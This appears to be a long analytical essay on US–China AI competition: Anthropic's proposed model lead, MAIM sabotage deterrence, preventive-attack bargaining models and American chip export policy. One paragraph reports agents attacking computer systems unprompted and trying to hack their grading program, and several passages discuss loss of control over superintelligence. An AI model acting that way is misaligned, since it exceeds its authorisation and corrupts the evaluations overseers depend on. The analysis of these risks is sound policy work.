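Much of Anthropic's language is defensive. The company wants America to defend its compute advantage, protect its innovations and avoid squandering its position. This language is reasonable for compute, where America already leads. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

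But the 12–24 month target is for models, where the lead is much smaller. Suppose the gap was six months when the paper appeared. For it to reach 12 months in two years, China's laboratories could make only nine months of progress for every twelve made by American ones. For it to reach 24 months, they could make only three. A state that wanted to preserve its position could settle for a constant six months, so the target is offensive when judged by its effect on the distribution of power.

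Anthropic could reply that the six months is the result of cheating, and that stopping the cheating would only restore the lead that American rules were supposed to protect. This argument works for smuggled chips, which are already illegal, but less well for foreign data centres, because American export law covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. The tighter controls on tools would also be new rules. As at the London naval conference, each side can choose a baseline that makes its own position look defensive.

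The paper names a number, which gives the strategy more of a stopping point than "as large as possible" did. In scenario one, however, the lead is still growing when it reaches that number. Anthropic also wants the lead for reasons besides safety from attack. A lead would help democracies set the rules for AI and get favourable terms from Beijing, and a guarantee that China would never use AI against the United States would do neither.

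The company's motive may still be defensive. It says that it fears automated repression and Chinese military dominance, hopes for peaceful relations, and does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. Its paper contains no plan to change China's government, whereas Amodei's 2024 essay envisioned AI helping to bring democracy to autocracies. Both documents have offensive aims, but a Chinese official who read only the company's paper would see less of a threat to the party's rule.

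### How a small lead might grow

Aschenbrenner was still predicting the first premise in 2024. By September 2026, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He gave this as a reason to slow down. It is much less certain how far the acceleration will go, and Segal warns that unexpected bottlenecks could still hold progress back.

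The second premise follows less directly from the first than it seems to. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms normally make AI about three times as efficient each year, or ten times every two years. Ten years of this would make it 100,000 times as efficient. If automated AI researchers made that much progress in one year, a developer a few months behind would face a much larger efficiency gap than it would at the normal pace.

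| Follower's delay | Gap in efficiency at the normal pace | Gap if a decade's progress takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 18 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 316 times |
| 12 months | 3.2 times | 100,000 times |

Faster research temporarily increases the advantage a lead gives, but the delay between leader and follower stays the same. A follower that makes the same discoveries six months later will have its own burst of progress six months later, and will catch up if the leader has run into limits by then. To lengthen the delay, the leader needs something else, such as more compute, better secrecy, or a willingness to use its temporary advantage against the follower.

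Anthropic's strategy relies on compute, because it argues that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and build stronger models, which then help with the next round of research. It cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. By Aschenbrenner's figures, that advantage is worth roughly a year of progress. He estimated that compute and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, or one order together, and an elevenfold advantage is slightly more than one order. If Chinese laboratories were also a year behind in algorithms, another half order of magnitude, the lead would be about eighteen months.

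The 12–24 month target is therefore plausible on its own assumptions, as long as Chinese laboratories do not steal the algorithms or distil the models. If algorithms contribute more than half of the progress, the same advantage in chips gives a shorter lead. A country with fewer chips could also make more progress with them if its government put most of them into one training run while American firms used theirs to serve customers.

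*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, implies some doubt that a lead would last. It advises American officials to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. If that could work for the United States, it could presumably work for China too.

### What a lead in models buys

Proponents make very large claims for the third premise. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants, ten million of whom work on drone manufacture and another ten million on weapons research. He writes that a country facing it, or even one that is three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Three years is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes to secure.

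In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, points out that turning a better model into a fleet of drones requires obtaining minerals, making components, generating power, training units and moving equipment to the fighting. He also asks what "leading in AI" means, since one country could have the best model while the other had better robots or used AI in more of its factories. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by enabling a cyberattack that the target can neither detect nor recover from. He accepts that the United States has to keep up with China.

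Amodei had conceded part of this in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that even very high intelligence would take time to get round limits such as the speed of the physical world, missing data and human institutions. Anthropic answers that some military capabilities are mostly software, and that a government could field a model's new ability to find vulnerabilities or control a drone swarm "in weeks, not years".

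The third premise is persuasive for cyber operations, because the Firefox developers put Mythos Preview to use within weeks, but less so for armed forces as a whole. By Graylin's figure, certifying a model for classified American work takes more than twelve months, which would use up most or all of a twelve-month lead. Armed forces also need hardware, such as the drones for a drone swarm. The premise is strongest where the leader needs only computers, and in those areas the lead also helps it repair its own defences before a rival can attack them.

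Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, disputes the premise that an early lead is decisive for economic power. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares two explanations of how industrial revolutions change the balance of power. In the usual explanation, a country dominates a new industry and profits from being first. Ding argues that the balance depends on how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use. This takes decades and large numbers of ordinary engineers.

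Ding's cases fit his explanation well. Before 1914 Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many kinds of manufacturing. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, though many people expected it to. Ding points out that American businesses adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more software engineers.

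If AI follows this pattern, a government should worry less about who builds the best model and more about hospitals, small manufacturers and technical colleges. It's not obvious which country this favours. Ding has argued that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, but a Council on Foreign Relations podcast is titled *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. Anthropic's paper puts intelligence first, but it also says that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply, which is a large concession to Ding's view.

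Proponents can answer that AI differs from electricity or computers because it can do some of the work of adopting it. People had to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent might learn a firm's procedures and rewrite its software in days. Ding's cases also concern economic growth over several decades, so they are weak evidence about a weapon that matters at once, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. But the argument for dominance usually depends on economic power as well, and a leader with a window of a year or two would have to spread AI through its economy far faster than any country has spread a comparable technology.

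CNAS takes a middle position. Its report assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how it could shift power between the United States and China. It says that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. It then describes five ways in which power could shift:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
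- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

The last two could easily weaken the country that gets AGI first. If it lost control of its systems or suffered mass unemployment, its rival might gain relative power without building AGI itself. CNAS's framework is therefore a better guide to what a government should prepare for than a simple race, in which the leader only gains.

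CNAS also divides the period into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The strategy of dominance depends almost entirely on the third phase, when only one state has AGI. If AGI arrives gradually and nobody can observe when it does, as CNAS thinks possible, the phases will have no clear boundaries. A government might then not know that it had the advantage until after losing it.

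### Setting terms for a cornered rival

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 is the closest historical test of the fourth premise. It lasted twice as long as Anthropic's longest target, yet the United States could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe or accept the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Atomic strikes probably could not have forced a surrender, as NSC-68 recognised, and Americans were unwilling to threaten mass killing to get better terms.

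China has a nuclear arsenal, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945. Aschenbrenner recognised this difficulty and argued that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage even over nuclear deterrents. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and improved missile defences might stop the rest. The leader would have to invent all of these, build them in quantity and trust them to work on the first attempt, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Without these technologies, a leader in AI could still outcompete China and defend itself better, but it could not dictate terms on anything that Chinese leaders would risk nuclear war to protect.

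The attempt could also be dangerous before it succeeded, because Chinese leaders who expected to be helpless in two years would have reason to act now. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Such an act would be a preventive attack, and the same fear leads to threats of sabotage.

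The coalition's offer to share benefits is supposed to prevent this, but China would have to give up competing first and then trust the coalition to keep sharing once it no longer needed China's cooperation. As Schelling noted about compellence, the target has to believe that the pressure will end once it complies. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" makes that harder to believe. He means a lasting victory for democracy, but 1991 was also the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power, a fate that Chinese leaders want to avoid. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference is more likely to interest them, although they would have no means of enforcing it.

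Proponents reply that a close race would be worse. Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race destabilising and says that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and make Beijing more willing to negotiate about AI safety. Sarah Kreps likewise argues, in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. A wide gap probably is safer than a close race once both sides accept it. But getting there is risky, because China's incentive to act is greatest while the gap is opening and Chinese leaders can still do something about it.

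### Whether the winner controls its own AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, attacked the coalition strategy within weeks of Amodei's 2024 essay. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called the strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's political preferences. His main reason was that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. If developers reached it before solving that problem, he argued, it would hardly matter which country they lived in, because neither government would be in charge. He wanted states to develop AI tools for particular purposes and forbid uncontrollable systems.

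Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, its rival has a strong reason to attack before that happens. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces could also overcome the people who built it. A government that did control such a system would need little from its own citizens, which would threaten democracy. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be too weak to cause these problems should also doubt that it is worth racing for.

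Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that a state in a trust dilemma gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only the other races. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections that raised this likelihood from 40 to 60 per cent would be enough to change its best choice from racing to holding back.

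Their conclusion depends on how governments rank the first two outcomes. A government confident that it can control superintelligence may well prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. American and Chinese leaders might also disagree about the danger, so that only one side faces a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, the argument shows that anyone who defends racing has to explain why superintelligence would overwhelm China but not its American owners.

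Recent incidents cast doubt on whether developers can control advanced AI. In September 2026, Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading its work. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control when he writes about safety, but treating the same systems as weapons that the state owning them can reliably control when he writes about China.

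Amodei can answer that both dangers are real, but that Chinese laboratories would run the same risks with less care, so if only the United States held back, the mistake would still be made, just by someone else. This is a strong argument against a unilateral halt but a weaker one against an agreement that binds both sides. Amodei himself favours trying for such an agreement if governments can deal with the difficulty of verifying it.

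Another problem is whether the right people would control the AI. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, accuses Amodei of preparing to hand dangerous AI to "the world's most lethal military machine" because he divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Amodei does worry about abuse by democratic governments, and in 2026 he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and letting courts or review panels switch them off. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models shows that a laboratory can guarantee little about how its government will use a lead.

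Anthropic's best answer on control is that a lead gives developers more time. A laboratory twelve months ahead can use some of that time for testing and still be first, while one two weeks ahead cannot. But if American companies use up a twelve-month lead making their AI safe, their rivals will have caught up by the time they finish, unless those rivals slow down too. If the companies keep the lead to gain power over China, they have to keep building stronger systems at full speed, with no extra time to learn how to control them.

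## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, 2025–2026

Most advocates of a decisive lead in AI treat a preventive attack by China as a risk to manage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on that risk in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the national commission that in 2021 recommended slowing rivals' chip industries. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a data company, when the paper appeared. They argued that a great power would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and that knowing this could deter each side from trying. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

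The strategy's first part, deterrence through MAIM, applies to great powers. The second, nonproliferation, would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard the parameters of their strongest models and build in safeguards against misuse. The third, competitiveness, means using AI to strengthen the American economy and armed forces, and includes making more AI chips at home in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan.

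### How MAIM would work

Under MAIM, a state watches its rivals' AI projects, mostly by spying. If a project seems likely to give a rival dominance, the state disrupts it. It might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically strike data centres. A rival that expects this has less reason to start such a project and more reason to negotiate.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers were already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They denied urging anyone to attack. To make the stand-off safer, they proposed that states tell one another which projects would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify what they were doing.

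The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call the comparison a teaching device and point out large differences.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threat | To retaliate after a nuclear attack | To attack before a rival's project succeeds |
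| The trigger | A nuclear strike | A project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| Need to know who attacked | Yes | No, according to its proponents |
| How long it has to work | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states can verify limits on AI |

The most important difference between sabotage and nuclear attack is the retaliation a state expects. A state that starts a nuclear war expects to be destroyed in return, whereas a state that disables a data centre may expect to go unpunished. Threats of sabotage are therefore easier to believe than nuclear threats, but states are also more likely to carry them out.

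Strategists often draw on nuclear history in this way, and Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz argues that a comparison can supply useful concepts and warnings even when the two things differ. She is replying to critics who object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. In one of the works she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a similar result with AI, since they expect states to accept inspections of their AI projects only when the alternative is sabotage.

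### Why a promise of restraint may not prevent an attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful bargain that each would prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon, in 1995, and Robert Powell, in 2006, explained that rational states may still fail to reach one because of a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously later, but no authority can hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

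Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, and one of them is about to make a breakthrough in AI. The other could win a share of 0.8 by force now but would lose 0.1 per period by fighting, so striking is worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most 1 in the first period. After the breakthrough, the rival will concede only what the weaker state could still gain by fighting.

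If the share that the weaker state could win by force has fallen to 0.1, the cost of fighting cancels it out. Waiting is then worth only 1 + (0.1 − 0.1) = 1, so the state strikes. If the share falls only to 0.6, waiting can be worth as much as 1 + (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.5, so the two states can reach a bargain. The dividing line is a share of 0.5.

The example assumes that a strike decides the outcome of both periods, that the states can divide the stakes in any proportion and value both periods equally, and that both know all the numbers. In the severe case, both states would prefer peacefully splitting the stakes 0.75 to 0.25 in each period over going to war. The declining state would get 1.5 in total and its rival 0.5, whereas war would leave the rival with 0.2 if it also lost 0.1 per period. But the rival would have no reason to keep to the split after its breakthrough.

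Changing the numbers shows what else affects the decision.

| Case | Share by force now | Cost per period | Share by force later | Striking | Waiting | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe decline | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | Strike |
| Mild decline | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Severe decline, costlier attack | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Severe decline, less effective attack | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |
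| Leader about to lose a monopoly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.65 | Strike |

These cases match the findings of a RAND study quite closely. Its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, names four main variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond to columns of the table, and the fourth concerns what the rival would do with its strength. If the declining state expected its rival to still leave it half the stakes in the second period, waiting would be worth up to 1.5 even after a severe decline.

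The two-period example understates the danger of a strike if AI dominance would be permanent. Suppose a militarily weaker state could gain a net 0.3 per period by force, or could get 1 in the first period by waiting and nothing afterward. Over two periods, force would bring it only 0.6, so it would not strike. Over ten periods, force would bring it 3, so it would.

A binding American guarantee would solve the problem, but it is hard to see what could bind a country that had already become dominant. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney suggests that American developers could specify that their AI must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a successor without this rule. Chinese leaders would have to trust that the rule was really in the model and would hold, and Delaney doubts that Washington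 would accept such a strict limit on itself.

MAIM is meant to avoid the commitment problem by limiting what states build, so that no state has to trust another's promise about how it will use what it has built. In the example, a rival that gives up its breakthrough concedes 0.7 in each period and keeps 0.6 in total. It would get only 0.2 after being attacked, so the threat of a strike should persuade it to give up the breakthrough. But the threatening state has to be able to tell whether its rival has done so.

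### Would AI shift power that much?

Fearon himself doubts it, at least between nuclear powers. In a paper for Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, he argues that this would require AGI to give its owner either a reliable way to destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons at once or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The target could add decoys, hide weapons in new places or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that arrived by sea or were smuggled in.

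Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. On this view, if an American laboratory had better AI, China's bargaining power would not collapse in a dispute over the survival of its government, though it might in one over marginal territory. Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the case for a preventive attack both by limiting what a country loses when its rival gets ahead in AI and by making the attack itself more dangerous.

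Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence, however. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than what it can do. According to the passage Clark quotes, preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

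MAIM faces a difficulty that Clark describes as a trap for AI policy in general. Leaders will make credible threats to stop superintelligence only if they believe it would be overwhelmingly powerful, but the same belief makes them more likely to attack. Warning them about the danger could therefore cause the conflict the warning was meant to prevent.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), an earlier version of the RAND study, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of preventive war was low in absolute terms. It judged that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The last case in the table shows a possible reason: a state that already has AGI may be able to attack more effectively and with less harm to itself, so even a modest expected loss from not attacking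 is enough to make it strike.

That finding is a problem for MAIM, which mainly concerns followers restraining a leader. An attack may be more likely to come from a leader that wants to keep its followers behind. Followers would then need to protect their own AI projects and could not rely on threatening the leader's.

### Unclear thresholds and hidden projects

A threat deters best when the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without people. They think this could turn a lead of months into superintelligence, and could also leave nobody in control of the result.

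Laboratories may approach this line gradually. Amodei has written that AI is already helping to build its successors. If people do 40 per cent of the research at a laboratory and their share halves every six months, it will fall to 2.5 per cent after two years, but no particular month will mark the start of a recursion. Delaney calls this a chance for "salami-slicing", in which the leader takes steps that are each too small to provoke an attack.

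Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the line is. This is a fair reply to the claim that deterrence always needs a precise threshold. But taking down a power grid is unusual and plainly hostile, whereas companies routinely train better models for commercial reasons. A government is therefore much more likely to cross a vague line unknowingly in AI than by attacking a power grid.

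David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could choose an earlier line if that proved wrong. An earlier line would be safer, but harder for a leading state to accept because it would forbid more AI research unrelated to dominance.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default for relations between AI powers, but says they would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Both could be lacking. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on a dominant state and its challenger, points out that missile tests are easy to detect, while developing or testing AGI may not be. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*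 argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure, which makes bargaining between people and AI more likely to fail. Two governments trying to judge each other's models would face the same difficulty.

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. That is true, but MAIM encourages states to prepare to act on false alarms. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one would be 14 per cent over three years and 40 per cent over ten. This cumulative risk is a good reason to treat MAIM as temporary, as its proponents do, and to develop ways of checking where chips are and what data centres are doing.

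### Dispersed computing and protected data centres

A state that expects sabotage can protect its AI projects by putting data centres underground, spreading a training run over many sites or keeping spare capacity. If it does this well enough, its rivals can no longer stop those projects, and MAIM no longer works.

Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting AI projects from sabotage would be very difficult in the near term. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Protection would also slow the leader down. Delaney adds that this delay might give China time to catch up, though he takes distributed training more seriously than Hendrycks and Khoja do as a way for the United States to keep racing.

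The larger disagreement is over whether states should protect their AI projects. The proponents of MAIM advise against protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, because vulnerable projects reassure rivals that they could still step in. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no rival expects an attack to succeed. In the two-period example, this would lower the share that the attacker could win by force. If that share fell below 0.6, the attacker would have no reason to strike even if it faced a severe decline.

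RAND's advice is sounder once the protection is in place, but building it could be dangerous, because a rival that saw American data centres being fortified would know it was losing its chance to stop them. Partial protection may be worse than either full protection or none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage but not to missiles, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack.

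The stricter security against theft that Aschenbrenner wanted would also make American models harder to sabotage. Delaney lists "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5", the strictest standard, among the policies that someone who prefers MAIM should support. Weak security might also reduce Chinese fears, because if Chinese spies can copy each new American model, China can follow closely behind and has less need to attack. Mueller thinks Beijing may prefer this "fast follower" strategy anyway and would then regard sabotage as counterproductive.

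### Escalation, and whether states would act

Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a cyberattack or act of sabotage might remain secret, and threats to retaliate do little to deter an attacker that doesn't expect to be identified. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who causes the loss.

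But they also say that early sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. A laboratory whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame faulty software and start again. The warning works only if the target knows that it was sabotaged and roughly who did it, and then it also knows whom to retaliate against.

Rehman and his colleagues doubt that the threat would deter even if everyone believed it, because a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If an attempt at dominance costs 1 and success is worth 10, a state that risks nothing else should try unless sabotage would stop it more than 90 per cent of the time. The proponents' best answer is that sabotage can still be useful when it does not prevent the attempt altogether. The racing state would have to spend money on protection and might choose slower, less alarming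 methods, though this would achieve less than keeping states from racing.

There are some historical examples of sabotage, but few of successful deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of the German atomic programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case the sabotage came before the target could hit the attackers' territory with nuclear weapons, and North Korea built a nuclear arsenal anyway. These precedents show that states will sabotage a weapons programme they fear, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the United States and China would sabotage each other's AI projects.

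Delaney gives the clearest estimate of how likely all this is. He takes China as the state making the threat and breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

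Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Delaney's estimates are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. Adding ten percentage points to each gives 39 per cent, and subtracting ten gives 15. The same estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which means that about two in five attacks would lead to continued confrontation.

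His doubts about the second claim are mostly political. Chinese leaders might fear retaliation, expect to catch up, or find an attack on American civilian companies too far outside normal conduct. Doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence also seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States, so Beijing might be taken by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, and that norms would change as governments understood the stakes. This makes preparation and low-level cyberattacks quite likely. Missile strikes would require national leaders to accept the risk of nuclear war, and routine intelligence work does not make that decision easier.

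### A defensive aim and an offensive method

MAIM's aim is defensive, in that a state that joins it wants to stop any rival from gaining dominance. The state can specify its demand, that the rival end its bid, and can confirm that the rival has done so. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject Rehman and his colleagues' charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They regard the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and say that others could consider the attempt an act of war.

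The method is offensive because it involves attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja call it "preemption", but the original paper more accurately describes the sabotage as preventive. A state that sabotages a rival's training run fears that the run might give the rival dominance months later, not that an attack is imminent. Americans who favoured preventive war after 1945 also feared a future shift in power. The distinction matters legally, since Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not.

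A defensive aim also requires the threatening state to accept the limits it imposes on others. If China sabotaged American projects while building superintelligence itself, it would be trying to overtake the United States, and Delaney thinks Washington would probably escalate. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to slow its own AI development in return for American restraint. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes seeking restraint through mutual assurance and resilience instead of threats.

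The third part of the strategy makes this harder to judge from outside. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces without seeking dominance, but the same data centres could also be used to seek dominance. Accepting MAIM would also require the United States to give up the 12–24 month lead that Anthropic recommends, if China regarded that lead as a step towards dominance. China, being behind, would give up only the hope of gaining such a lead later.

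## American policy between denial, sales and talks, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 the US government denied China some chips, offered to sell it others, promoted American AI in the rest of the world and opened talks with Beijing, sometimes in the same week. It has not adopted any single proposal, such as threats of sabotage or a coalition of democracies, as its strategy for AI. Each decision had a recognisable idea behind it, but the ideas often conflicted, and officials reversed several decisions within months.

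### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

The chip rules of 2022–2024 were aimed mainly at China. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, could each import about 50,000 H100-class chips up to 2027, or twice as many if they signed a security agreement with Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

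The plan was to use American control of chips to decide where frontier AI could exist. If nearly all the largest data centres were in the United States and allied countries, China would find it harder to rent them or steal from them. Countries in the middle tier would have to accept American security standards to get more chips. The plan was largely defensive because it would have kept compute concentrated where it already was, but much of the burden fell on countries friendly to the United States.

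In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and partner governments had protested, and officials complained that the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status. That week President Trump toured the Gulf and announced plans for huge AI data centres in the region. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left companies unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

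### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is an offensive aim. Most of its roughly ninety recommendations were about building faster at home, with fewer regulations and quicker permits for data centres and power plants.

The foreign part of the plan promoted AI exports instead of rationing them. The United States would export its full "stack" of chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. An executive order issued the same day told the Commerce Department to help groups of companies offer complete packages abroad. The reasoning was that countries would build AI on Huawei's technology if American companies could not meet the demand, and that they would rarely switch once their engineers, data centres and government offices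 depended on one supplier.

The plan also recommended stricter denial by exploring ways to check where advanced chips are, extending export controls to more of the components in chipmaking tools, and pressing allies to adopt matching restrictions, with tariffs as a possible penalty if they refuse. These measures are compatible with exporting AI to friendly countries as long as the chips stay there, but they conflict with it when those countries have Chinese customers, as Malaysia and Singapore do.

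### Nvidia's H20 and H200

The plan left open whether the United States should also try to make China dependent on American chips. The administration had already changed its mind on this twice. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fall just under the 2023 limits, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July officials promised to license the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from them.

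Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government.

| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could legally buy | Processing score | Terms |
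| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | No licence |
| April to July 2025 | None of this class | – | Officials withheld licences |
| July to December 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | Licence, then a 15 per cent payment |
| From January 2026 | H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case licence, limited volume, 25 per cent payment |

The H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved sales of such chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covered chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chips also had to be on sale already in the United States, so Nvidia could not design a new one just for China, as it had done with the A800 and H20. Sellers had to certify that exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of those to American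 users.

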